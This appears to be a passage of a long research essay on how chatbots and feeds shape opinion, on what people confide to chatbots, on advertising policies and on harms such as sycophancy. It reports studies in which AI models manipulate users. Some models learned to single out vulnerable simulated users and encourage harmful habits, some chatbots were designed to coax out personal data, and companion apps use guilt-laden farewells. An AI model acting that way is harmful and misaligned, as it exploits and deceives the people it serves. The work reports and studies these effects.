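Chatbots also give their operators more precise control. A company that wants its feed to favour a tax has to find posts that support it and raise their scores, while a company with a chatbot can add a sentence to the system prompt. Outsiders probably have more influence over feeds than over chatbots, because anyone can post and learn which posts rank highly. To influence a chatbot, they have to publish material that it will find or learn from. Zac and Gal report that firms are already testing ways to make their products more visible in chatbots' recommendations.

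Chatbots and recommender systems can both be biased without anyone intending it. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the platform. ChatGPT's preference for established brands may also be unintended. Such a bias can do as much damage as a deliberate one, and a rule that bans only intentional manipulation wouldn't stop it.

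### Detecting influence and undoing it

Users can see the posts in their feed but not the ones it left out, so they can't easily judge its bias. Researchers can judge it better by collecting many people's feeds. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to collect 196 million items from participants' feeds without relying on the platforms to hand over data, but they needed thousands of volunteers because everyone's feed is different.

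Auditors can question a chatbot themselves, without volunteers. In the book experiment, the promotional chatbots' descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than their descriptions of other books. When the chatbots were told to hide their aim, the difference was still 29 words. An auditor who didn't know the sponsors could look for products that kept getting longer or warmer descriptions than similar ones. Zac and Gal also found that a neutral language model could identify manipulative framing with moderate accuracy.

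Some steering would be harder to detect. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which used simulated shoppers, describes an assistant that favours a product through the questions it asks. For example, if the sponsored laptop is light but has a poor battery, the assistant might ask the shopper how much weight matters and never mention batteries. She answers truthfully and ends up with a laptop that fits her answer but runs out of power quickly. An auditor who checked only whether the recommendation matched her stated needs would find nothing wrong.

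Influence often persists after people stop using the system that caused it. People who leave X's ranked feed still follow the activists they found there, so the feed can go on affecting what they read. A chatbot leaves no such list of accounts, and most of the effect of a single political conversation wears off within months. Its effect on opinions therefore looks easier to reverse, but regular users have repeated conversations, and no study has tracked people after they stopped using a slanted chatbot.

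People stick with their choices longer than with their opinions. After the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told people which books were sponsored and let them reconsider. Among people who had talked to a promotional chatbot, the share who kept their book instead of taking the dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points. In the search group, it fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. Most people who had kept a book still wanted it after learning about the sponsorship. They may have come to like their choice or not thought it worth reconsidering.

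### Whether chatbots push everyone the same way

Some writers think chatbots could bring public opinion together after social media divided it. Dan Williams made this argument in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. His main claim, quoted in Roper (2026), *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, is that social media moved power from experts to the masses, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". Matthews's *Pro-social media* calls language models a "converging" medium. Companies train them in similar ways on similar text, so they give similar accounts of the world, even to people who would prefer a different one.

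In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested the idea for the Financial Times. He found that Grok nudged conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. On average, all four moved users with extreme views towards the middle, and they almost never endorsed conspiracy theories about elections or vaccines. According to Hvylya, the chatbots were talking to simulated users about 61 topics, so the test can show which way a chatbot pushes but not how far real people would move.

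*DeliberationBench* compares chatbots with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Its 4,088 American participants either discussed policies with one of six models, none of which had instructions to persuade, or talked about travel. All six models had similar effects on opinions, which tended to shift in the same direction as they had after deliberative polls on the same policies.

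But people can move in the same direction without getting any closer to agreement. Suppose a Republican rates a plan for solar power at 3 out of 10 and a Democrat rates it at 8. If a chatbot raises both ratings by 1, they are still 5 points apart. Kroner Dale and colleagues found that the gap between the parties shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but didn't shrink after conversations with chatbots. Opinions as a whole became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the control group. The researchers suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear more than human opponents would.

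A company's instructions can change how a chatbot affects polarisation. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which GPT-4o, instructed to depolarise, brought people's views on support for Ukraine closer together. Some of the effect remained a month later, but dislike between political opponents hardly changed. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that chatbots can drive opinions apart by affirming what each user already thinks, while making people more civil to the other side.

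Personalisation could weaken chatbots' tendency to draw users towards a common view. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites research in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after prolonged use of language models. The paper argues for models that adapt to individuals, but acknowledges that they could leave people with fewer shared facts. A chatbot that adapts too much would start to produce something like the filter bubbles that critics have long blamed on feeds.

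The other half of the argument, that feeds divide people, also has mixed support. Burn-Murdoch found that people who post on social media are more extreme than the general population, but this doesn't show that feeds made their readers more extreme. X's feed moved people in the same direction and had no detectable effect on how much they disliked the other party.

A model could also shift opinion without talking anyone round, by editing what people write to one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studies this possibility mathematically. In a simple version, each person's opinion is a mixture of their original view and the average of what they hear from others, with a weight s on what they hear. If a model moves every message by b points in the same direction, the group's average eventually moves by

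s × b / (1 − s)

With s at 0.75 and b at 1 point, the average moves by 3 points, because people repeat opinions that the model has already shifted and the model then shifts them again. If the model edits only one message in ten, the average moves by 0.3 points. Real people don't average opinions so neatly, and some would notice that the edited message wasn't what they meant. But the calculation shows how a bias too small to measure in one conversation could add up if many people used the same model.

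### Feeds with chatbots in them

Products increasingly combine a feed with a chatbot, but all these comparisons treat the two as separate. According to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, X users ask Grok to check other people's posts thousands of times a day. One user asked whether Keir Starmer and Bill Gates were trying to eliminate livestock by 2030, and Grok said they weren't. In cases like this, the feed picks the post, the user asks about it, and the chatbot writes an answer that other users can read. Both corrections and mistakes can therefore reach people who would never have asked. The same company also ranks the posts and runs the chatbot that checks them.

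Shops and search engines are also combining chatbots with recommender systems. Amazon has built a chatbot, Rufus, into its store, and search engines now put generated advice above or among their results. Zac and Gal point out that shoppers used to find reviews, advertisements and listings in different places and could decide how much to trust each, whereas a single generated answer mixes them together. Companies are also experimenting with sponsored content in chatbots, although Salvi and colleagues note that the industry had earlier called such advertising a "last resort".

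Chatbots can also bring up subjects that users hadn't thought of, which is a strength of feeds. In the UBI experiment, the daily news summary and suggested questions did this.

A combined product could have the reach of a feed and the persuasiveness of a conversation. In the invented example used earlier to explain the influence formula, a post reached 90% of people and moved each of them by 0.5 points, an average of 0.45 points before any forgetting, while a conversation moved people by 10 points. Now suppose one in twenty of the people who see the post tap a button to ask a chatbot about it. The conversations add

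0.90 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points

which doubles the total. An experiment that changed only the ranking would miss how the chatbot answered, and one that paid people to chat would miss how many would have tapped the button. Researchers would need to vary the ranking and the chatbot's instructions separately, on a product that people already use.

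## What people tell chatbots and how it can be used

A company that owns both a feed and a chatbot can use people's conversations with the chatbot to decide what they see in the feed. Meta has done this on Facebook and Instagram since 16 December 2025. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats with its assistant, Meta AI, about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. Few people would mind that, but people also talk to chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages, and some find this easier than talking to a friend.

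### Why people confide in chatbots

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Many liked being able to talk at any hour without being judged. One found it easier to tell Replika things because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you", and didn't want to burden other people. A chatbot also doesn't know the user's friends, so it won't repeat to them what the user said. Several participants were more willing to seek support from the chatbot than from people they knew.

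Apparent empathy also encourages people to confide in chatbots, even when they don't believe the empathy is real. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had at some point felt that a chatbot was empathic. Most thought a chatbot couldn't share their feelings or care about them as a person would. They still told it things they would otherwise have kept to themselves, because it seemed to understand their situation in depth and gave useful help. Reminding people that they are talking to a machine may therefore do little to stop them from confiding in it.

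People tend to reciprocate when someone confides in them, and this seems to happen even when the confidence comes from software. Cao and colleagues cite experiments by Lee and others in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings.

People who tell a friend a secret may worry about what the friend will think and whom the friend will tell. Chiu and Foote call this kind of concern horizontal privacy. People who tell a chatbot a secret may also worry about the company that stores the conversation, which Chiu and Foote call vertical privacy. Nearly everything that makes a chatbot feel safe concerns horizontal privacy. Chiu and Foote's participants knew about the company and held some things back (one described sharing "medium range" secrets), but many felt uncertain or powerless about what the company did with what they shared.

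### What a confession adds to a click

Take again the woman whose husband has moved out and who watches videos about divorce. Suppose 2% of users are going through a separation, and that 30% of them watch several such videos in a week, compared with 3% of everyone else. The chance that someone who watches them is separating is then

(0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. Five out of six of these viewers would be law students, worried sisters or people who enjoy gossip about celebrities. That is good enough for a law firm that wants to advertise, since these viewers are eight times as likely as the average user to need a divorce lawyer. It would be a poor basis for writing to any of them personally.

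If a woman tells a chatbot that her partner has left, that removes most of the doubt about her situation, and she will probably add what she fears and what she plans to do next. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* notes that people often reveal more in a conversation than in a search query. They do so partly because a chatbot gives better answers to people who explain their situation. A chatbot can also write a message for a woman who fears losing the house but not the children, even if nobody has ever posted one like it.

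Confessions have their own weaknesses as data, because people can lie or leave out facts, such as an affair that came before a separation. Confessions can also put other people in a company's records. A wife may tell a chatbot about her husband, who has never used one himself. Naidu (2025) points out in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, a note on changes to Facebook's privacy policy, that Facebook also records what other people tell Meta AI about a user.

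### Chatbots designed to draw people out

In these examples, people volunteer personal information. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how much more a chatbot could get if its operator wanted it to. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open models with four approaches:

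- an ordinary chatbot with no special aim;
- a direct chatbot that openly asked for personal details;
- a helpful chatbot that answered the person's question before asking for details;
- a sympathetic chatbot that also offered understanding and reassurance.

Participants could talk about whatever they liked. They knew only that the study was about their experience of the chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers told them the study's real purpose and let them withdraw their data. Software then counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation, using a list of 103 categories.

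Most people told the ordinary chatbot almost nothing about themselves. All three of the others obtained significantly more, and the direct and helpful ones obtained the most. But people found these two intrusive, and many lied to them. The researchers confirmed that 40 people had given false details, 33 of them to the direct or helpful chatbot, four to the sympathetic one and three to the ordinary one.

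The sympathetic chatbot collected less information in total, but people trusted it as much as the ordinary one and were no more likely to say they had lied to it. An operator who wanted accurate information and no complaints would probably choose this approach. Zhan and colleagues call it the most effective, which is fair if effectiveness includes avoiding suspicion, but not if it means only the amount of information collected.

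Much of the difference came from asking, since the ordinary chatbot rarely asked for anything. The researchers therefore also tried a form that offered people a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Of the people given the form, 24% gave some details and 6% answered everything. Of those who talked to one of the three chatbots that asked for details, more than 90% gave some and more than 80% answered every request. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people could see that the form was optional, and refusing a question in the middle of a conversation feels rude. That awkwardness may explain much of the chatbots' advantage.

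The count gives a person's age the same weight as their diagnosis. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often mentioned income and health conditions. The study therefore doesn't show that a chatbot can easily get a stranger's most sensitive information in one conversation. On the other hand, the participants had no history with these chatbots, the models were small or old by current standards, and the largest of the three seemed to obtain more without making people much more suspicious. An operator can also build something similar with only a system prompt. Zhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's store alone offers more than three million custom chatbots, many of them by outside developers.

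### Whether personal knowledge helps a chatbot persuade

The best-known evidence that personal facts make a chatbot more persuasive comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), which Salvi and others later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The paper reports an experiment in which 820 people debated online against another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received basic facts about the person they were debating. Each condition had 150 debates.

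With those facts, GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds than a human opponent of bringing people closer to its side. For example, if a human opponent won over 40% of people, the odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising them by 81.7% gives 1.21, so GPT-4 would win over about 55%. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were only 21.3% higher than a human's, which would mean winning over about 45% in the same example. That difference could easily have been due to chance. Human debaters didn't benefit from the facts.

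The study's main comparison was with human opponents, however, and the value of the facts depends on comparing GPT-4 with itself:

1.817 / 1.213 ≈ 1.5

So the facts seem to have raised its odds by about half, but both figures behind that estimate are uncertain. The margin of error on the 81.7% runs from 26% to 161%, and the ratio of the two figures is even less certain.

Larger experiments have found much smaller effects. In the *Science* study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues gave chatbots information about people's demographics or their initial attitude to the issue. They put this information in the prompt, trained models on it, and used it to choose among draft replies. These methods had a small effect compared with the other changes they tested. Argyle and colleagues found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to a person's background were no more persuasive than its general ones.

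Tailoring messages may matter more in advertising than in arguments about policy. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Matz and others in which ChatGPT matched messages to people's personality or political ideology. These messages had more influence than general ones, including on how much people were willing to pay. Perhaps there is no strong argument for a product, so tone and imagery count for more, whereas for a policy such as a road charge there are many relevant facts that would appeal to almost anyone.

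Another reason to expect small effects in these trials is that a chatbot in the "non-personalised" group still reads everything the person types. If a man writes that he opposes a road charge because he works nights and there are no buses, the chatbot can answer that point without knowing that he is 46 and went to university. The trials measure the effect of giving the chatbot a few facts at the start of a conversation, but the person may reveal more useful ones within minutes.

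The facts were also quite general. A person's age, education and party allow only a rough guess about what will persuade them, while something they confide can be far more specific. Suppose a woman told her chatbot in March that she drives her father to hospital three times a week and can barely afford the petrol. If the chatbot were instructed in May to defend the road charge, it could tell her about an exemption for hospital visits, which would be useful, true and very persuasive. It could also hint that her father will suffer if the charge fails and traffic gets worse. That would exploit her fear and count as manipulation under most of the definitions discussed earlier. None of these trials gave a chatbot anything like what she confided.

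The first conspiracy experiment came somewhat closer, since the model received each believer's own reasons, but it didn't isolate the effect of those reasons. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), some participants supplied a real decision from their own lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and the researchers turned it into the claim under debate. A direct test would combine these approaches by having people discuss a decision that matters to them and giving only half of the chatbots notes from their earlier conversations about it. Researchers would need to choose carefully which decisions they let a chatbot influence.

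### Five days of relationship advice

Personal knowledge might also work more slowly, by making people feel close to a chatbot and keen to follow its advice. Akbulut and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, tested this with 992 people who each spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a chatbot for relationship advice. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. The researchers assigned people at random to one of three versions:

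- a chatbot with no personal information, which started afresh every day;
- a chatbot with memory, which received a summary of the person's earlier conversations;
- a chatbot with a profile, based on a long survey that everyone had filled in beforehand about their lives, habits and personality.

People rated the second and third versions as much more personalised. For most outcomes, though, the version they used mattered less than how many days they had used the chatbot.

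| Outcome | Change per day without personalisation | Difference that personalisation made |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | None detected |
| How deep and intimate people thought the conversation was | +0.11 | None detected |
| Personal details counted in the conversation | +0.16 | A further +0.10 per day with memory |
| Willingness to take the advice | +0.08 | Lower on day one with memory or a profile, then a further +0.05 per day with a profile |

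Closeness rose by about 0.15 points from each day to the next, or about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. The average difference between any two versions was at most 0.06 points, a tenth as much, and could be chance. So people can grow closer to a chatbot that doesn't remember them, and an hour and a half of conversation spread over a week seems to be enough.

The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot, but everybody used one on all five days. Without a group that, for example, kept a diary about the same relationships instead, it is hard to know how much of the rise came from talking to a chatbot, how much from thinking about one's relationships every day, and how much from answering the same questions five times.

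Memory may have led people to reveal more about themselves. The count of personal details averaged 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without personalisation, a difference of about 10% that just missed statistical significance. People with the memory version didn't rate their conversations as more intimate, so they may not have noticed that they were revealing more. After the study, participants in all three groups thought it more acceptable to share intimate information with an AI than they had before. Their views on seeking advice, care or friendship from a chatbot changed less.

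On the first day, people using either personalised version were less willing to take its advice than people using the plain version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may seem presumptuous if it appears to know people before they have got to know it. But the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day and differed from the plain version only in its instructions to personalise. The wording of those instructions is therefore a likelier explanation, at least for people using the memory version.

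In a separate task at the end, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept more of the impossible suggestions. People who had used the memory version accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for personal advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Comfort with asking people had fallen since the start in the plain and memory groups, but comfort with asking friends and experts held steady in the profile group. Akbulut and colleagues think a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire may feel more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, than one that recalls yesterday's conversation as a friend would. This explanation is plausible, but it is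 a guess about one result among many. It fits an earlier trial by Kirk and others, in which access to past chats made people see a chatbot more as a friend than as a tool but didn't affect their social or emotional health.

The study shows how people respond, over five days and on assigned topics, to a chatbot that has personal information about them and is trying to help. Nobody had told these chatbots to sell anything or to change anyone's politics. We therefore can't tell from the study how people would respond if the operator had another aim, or if the chatbot had been collecting private information from them for two years.

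### What companies keep

A chatbot could realistically hold two years of a user's confidences, because several large chatbots now have memory on by default or let users turn it on with a single setting. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI acknowledges that sensitive information can end up in memory if people share it.

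If a man tells ChatGPT about his depression and later deletes the chat, a saved note about the depression may remain, because ChatGPT stores chats and notes separately. To remove the information, he has to delete both, along with any other file or chat that mentions it, and OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days. Telling ChatGPT not to mention the subject again stops it from coming up but doesn't delete the information. A temporary chat creates no memories unless he saves it afterwards.

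OpenAI may use the chats and remembered information of personal accounts to improve its models if a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on, and users can turn it off. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from business, education and healthcare accounts.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as updated in October 2026, says that human reviewers, including contractors, read a sample of chats to improve Google's services. It asks people not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google separates the chats from users' accounts before sending them to contractors. It deletes chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period, but keeps reviewed ones for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

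People can stop Google from training on future chats by turning off a setting called "Keep activity". Google then stores each chat for only 72 hours, so users also lose their long-term history. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* criticizes Google for making users give up more for privacy than they do with ChatGPT, where they can refuse training and keep using the chatbot much as before. Even with the setting off, Google may use chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect its users and the public.

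When a company trains a model on a user's confession, the conversation becomes a tiny part of the data that shapes the model for everyone. This doesn't give the company a file on that user, although Zhan and colleagues cite research in which models reproduced names and phone numbers from their training data. Chatbot memory is a more direct route to influence, because it adds the confession to the model's input whenever the software rates it as relevant.

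### Advertising based on conversations

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had added Britain, Brazil, Japan and several other countries (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026), and it then announced an expansion to 31 European countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). Only adults on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan see the ads. The main providers have quite different rules.

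| Chatbot | Do chats affect advertisements? | Sensitive topics | Choices for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes: the current chat, and past chats and memory if personalisation is on | No advertisements near chats about health, mental health or politics | Turn off personalisation, pay more, or accept lower limits without advertisements |
| Meta AI | Yes, on Facebook and Instagram | Meta doesn't use chats about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other topics for advertisements | Adjust preferences, but no way to opt out |
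| Gemini | No | – | – |
| Claude | No, and Claude has no advertisements | – | – |

The point about opting out comes from TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*, and the rest comes from the companies. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that, in Europe, OpenAI needs users' consent to use their earlier chats to choose advertisements, but not to match an advertisement to the current chat.

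According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads appear below the answer, clearly labeled, and a separate system chooses them. Advertisers can't influence what ChatGPT writes, and they receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. If OpenAI keeps to this, advertisers can't have ChatGPT promote their products the way the chatbot in the book experiment did. The system that chooses the ads is a recommender system, but it has much better information about users than most.

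The protections for sensitive subjects have gaps. OpenAI's rule only limits where advertisements appear. A woman who discusses her insomnia will see none beside that chat, but OpenAI's published rules don't clearly prevent the chat from affecting which advertisements she sees the next day, when she asks for a recipe. Meta's rule applies to the subject wherever the advertisement appears, which closes that gap for health. However, Meta doesn't name relationships or money among the protected subjects, so a woman who discusses her separation might well start to see advertisements for lawyers and lenders. Meta's promise also covers only advertisements, although Meta uses chats to choose posts and videos too. A month of videos about bitter divorces could affect her more than an advertisement would.

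Anthropic objects even to advertisements that are fully separate from the answers. It argues that they give a company a reason to keep people talking, although the most useful conversation may be short, and that advertising tends to spread once a company depends on the income. This argument also suits Anthropic's interests, because it sells subscriptions and business contracts. OpenAI replies, in effect, that advertisements pay for free access and that it doesn't optimise for time spent. In March it reported that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures.

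All of these rules can change. Google has promised to tell users clearly if Gemini chats start to affect advertisements, and Anthropic has promised to explain its reasons if it reconsiders. Neither promise covers what people confided before the change.

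## Harms to people who confide in chatbots

Rules on data and advertising limit how a company can later use what people confide to its chatbot, but the conversation itself can also harm people, even if no one sells their data. A chatbot might assure a man that he was right to shout at his daughter, become the only one he talks to, or give him a bad answer in a crisis.

### Well-being and how much people disclose

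The most detailed evidence on disclosure comes from Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used it for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They asked people how comfortable they felt telling chatbots personal things. They also combined six questions about matters such as life satisfaction and loneliness into a well-being score, which averaged a little under 5.

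Only 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, although 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". People who came mainly for companionship tended to have lower well-being than other users, and the gap was wider among those who disclosed more. If d is the number of standard deviations by which someone's disclosure exceeds the average, the estimated gap is

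−0.28 − 0.38 × d

| Willingness to disclose | Well-being of companionship users, compared with other users who disclose as much |
|---|---|
| 1 SD below average | 0.10 higher |
| Average | 0.28 lower |
| 1 SD above average | 0.66 lower |

Among people who used chatbots mainly for reasons other than companionship, those who disclosed more had very slightly higher well-being. The pattern in the table depends on only about 130 companionship users. When Zhang and colleagues instead identified companionship from people's own descriptions of their chatbots, the level of disclosure made no significant difference.

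These are correlations, and the chatbots may not have caused the low well-being. The users who disclosed the most were probably unhappy before they opened the app, and had more to disclose as a result. In the chats that 237 users donated, 61% of the conversations with the most disclosure were about emotional distress, 18% were about suicidal thoughts and 17.5% were about substance use. One user who remembered being called "bad" by foster parents asked whether the chatbot could be a pretend parent. The donated chats may also make users look more troubled than they are, because people with lower well-being were more likely to donate, according to the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

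Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and more willing to confide in them. If chatbots made up for missing friends, a small social network should have mattered less to the well-being of those who used chatbots for companionship. The researchers found no sign of this, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out some benefit.

The same team then went back to its participants about a year later. In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 439 of 1,182 people answered a second survey. How much they had disclosed in the first survey had no significant direct link to their well-being a year later. But people who were disclosing a lot at the time of the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives the size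 of this indirect route:

−0.15 × 0.15 ≈ −0.02 SD

That is very small, and the direction of causation is also uncertain. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use and well-being. Someone who had become depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and started confiding in a chatbot for that reason. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that chatbot use displaced human contact, but two surveys aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

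### When researchers choose the subject

Two trials got closer to an answer by randomly assigning topics to people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. One group received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Another got impersonal topics, such as how historical events had shaped technology, and a third could talk about anything.

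People with personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.06 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (on a scale from 1 to 5) than people who chose their own topics. These differences, about 0.04 and 0.08 SD, are too small for anyone to notice in their own life. The researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, which was longer in the free-choice group, and this may have slightly distorted the comparison.

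The study is better known for finding that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result has the same weakness as the Character.AI surveys. The average was about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. There was also no group without a chatbot, so it is impossible to tell whether the slight fall in loneliness across the whole study came from ChatGPT or from the season.

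A larger trial in Britain found a clearer effect of personal conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal matters or about British politics (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Those who discussed emotional and personal matters relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more out of 100 than those who discussed politics, and felt 6.7 points more comfortable sharing personal information. Both gaps widened during the month.

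The two trials measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether personal conversation creates dependence. The British trial's measure of "reliance" included acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, both of which are unlikely to follow from a conversation about tax policy. Fang and colleagues asked whether people felt distressed when separated from the chatbot and whether they felt they needed it. They also compared people assigned personal topics with people who chose their own, and the second group may well have talked about themselves too.

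Neither trial tested what happens when desperate people confide in a chatbot. A daily gratitude exercise is very different from telling a chatbot about an assault, and researchers can't ethically assign people to be in crisis. The trials are better evidence about ordinary users, for whom a few minutes of personal conversation a day seems to do little harm or good within a month.

### Advice that takes the user's side

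A person who confides a problem usually wants advice, and training on people's approval can make that advice too agreeable. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to read his wife's messages. One reply tells him that anyone would have been suspicious, and another that he broke her trust. If raters prefer the sympathetic reply 60% of the time, the formula for reward models given earlier puts its score higher by

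ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.4

Training then makes sympathetic replies more likely, even when the man is plainly in the wrong. The raters lose nothing if he follows the advice, and they don't include his wife.

Training chatbots directly on users' reactions can cause more harm. In 2024 Marcus Williams and others trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise them from the conversation and treat them differently, for example by encouraging a harmful habit while giving everyone else sensible answers. The users weren't real and the models were small by current standards, but a company that checked only replies to typical users would have missed the problem.

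OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. People who tried the update before its release had mostly liked it.

Flattery in chatbots didn't end with that update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The Decoder describes the case of someone who had hung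 their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. Reddit's top answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

Reddit's readers can be wrong too, and they also hear only one side. It matters more whether an agreeable reply changes what people do. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people each discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half used a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other half used one that endorsed them less often.

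People who talked to the agreeable version felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or try to put things right, by about half a point. The effects were larger in two other experiments, in which people read replies to invented conflicts. It made no difference whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether people thought it came from a human or an AI.

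One reason may be that the agreeable chatbot, according to a 2025 preprint of the same paper, mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to bring up their point of view. This resembles the rational manipulation described earlier, in which someone leaves out a relevant fact, except that here the omission need not have been intentional.

The experiment compared two chatbots but had no group that talked to neither, so part of the difference could come from the blunter version making people more willing to apologise. It also measured only what people intended to do, and people often don't follow through on their intentions. Still, participants trusted the agreeable version more and were keener to use it again. A company that judged its chatbot by user ratings or return visits would have picked the version that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

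People seem to act on what chatbots advise. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, many about their health, career or relationships. Of those who discussed such problems, 75% later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that 60% followed it even when the problem was severe and the advice had high stakes.

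These figures are self-reported, and "following advice" may mean anything from going to bed earlier to leaving a husband. But they are striking compared with the evidence on politics, where chatbots' influence is limited mainly because people seldom raise the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband is already paying attention to it and wants its answer to affect her decision.

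Advice from GPT-4o doesn't seem to have hurt people on average, or helped them for long. Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting difference in well-being between people who got advice and people who had a casual conversation. Some people may still have made good decisions and others terrible ones, which an average wouldn't show. People also don't accept all the advice they get. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which few people took an AI's moral advice when the reasons given for it were bad.

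Chatbots should also be compared with the other places people go for advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted advice on Reddit, overall and for effectiveness and warmth. The experts judged only the text of the answers and didn't see what happened to anyone who followed them. Still, someone who could otherwise ask only strangers on the internet may well be better off with a chatbot, even if its answers are a little too kind.

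### Attachment and saying goodbye

A chatbot that people enjoy confiding in can also be hard to leave. The begging companion app described earlier was invented, but real apps use similar tactics. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit by Julian De Freitas and others of six large companion apps. Five used emotional pressure when users said goodbye. Some messages were meant to make the user feel guilty, others hinted at something the user would miss, and in some the character pretended to hold the user back physically.

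These tactics kept people in a general population sample engaged for longer, so they don't work only on people who are already attached. It is less clear whether they do lasting harm. Some people may write back because they are annoyed, or because it feels rude not to. But an app that counts messages will record an annoyed reply as engagement. A company that tests farewells by this measure may therefore end up with a manipulative one, even if nobody asked for it.

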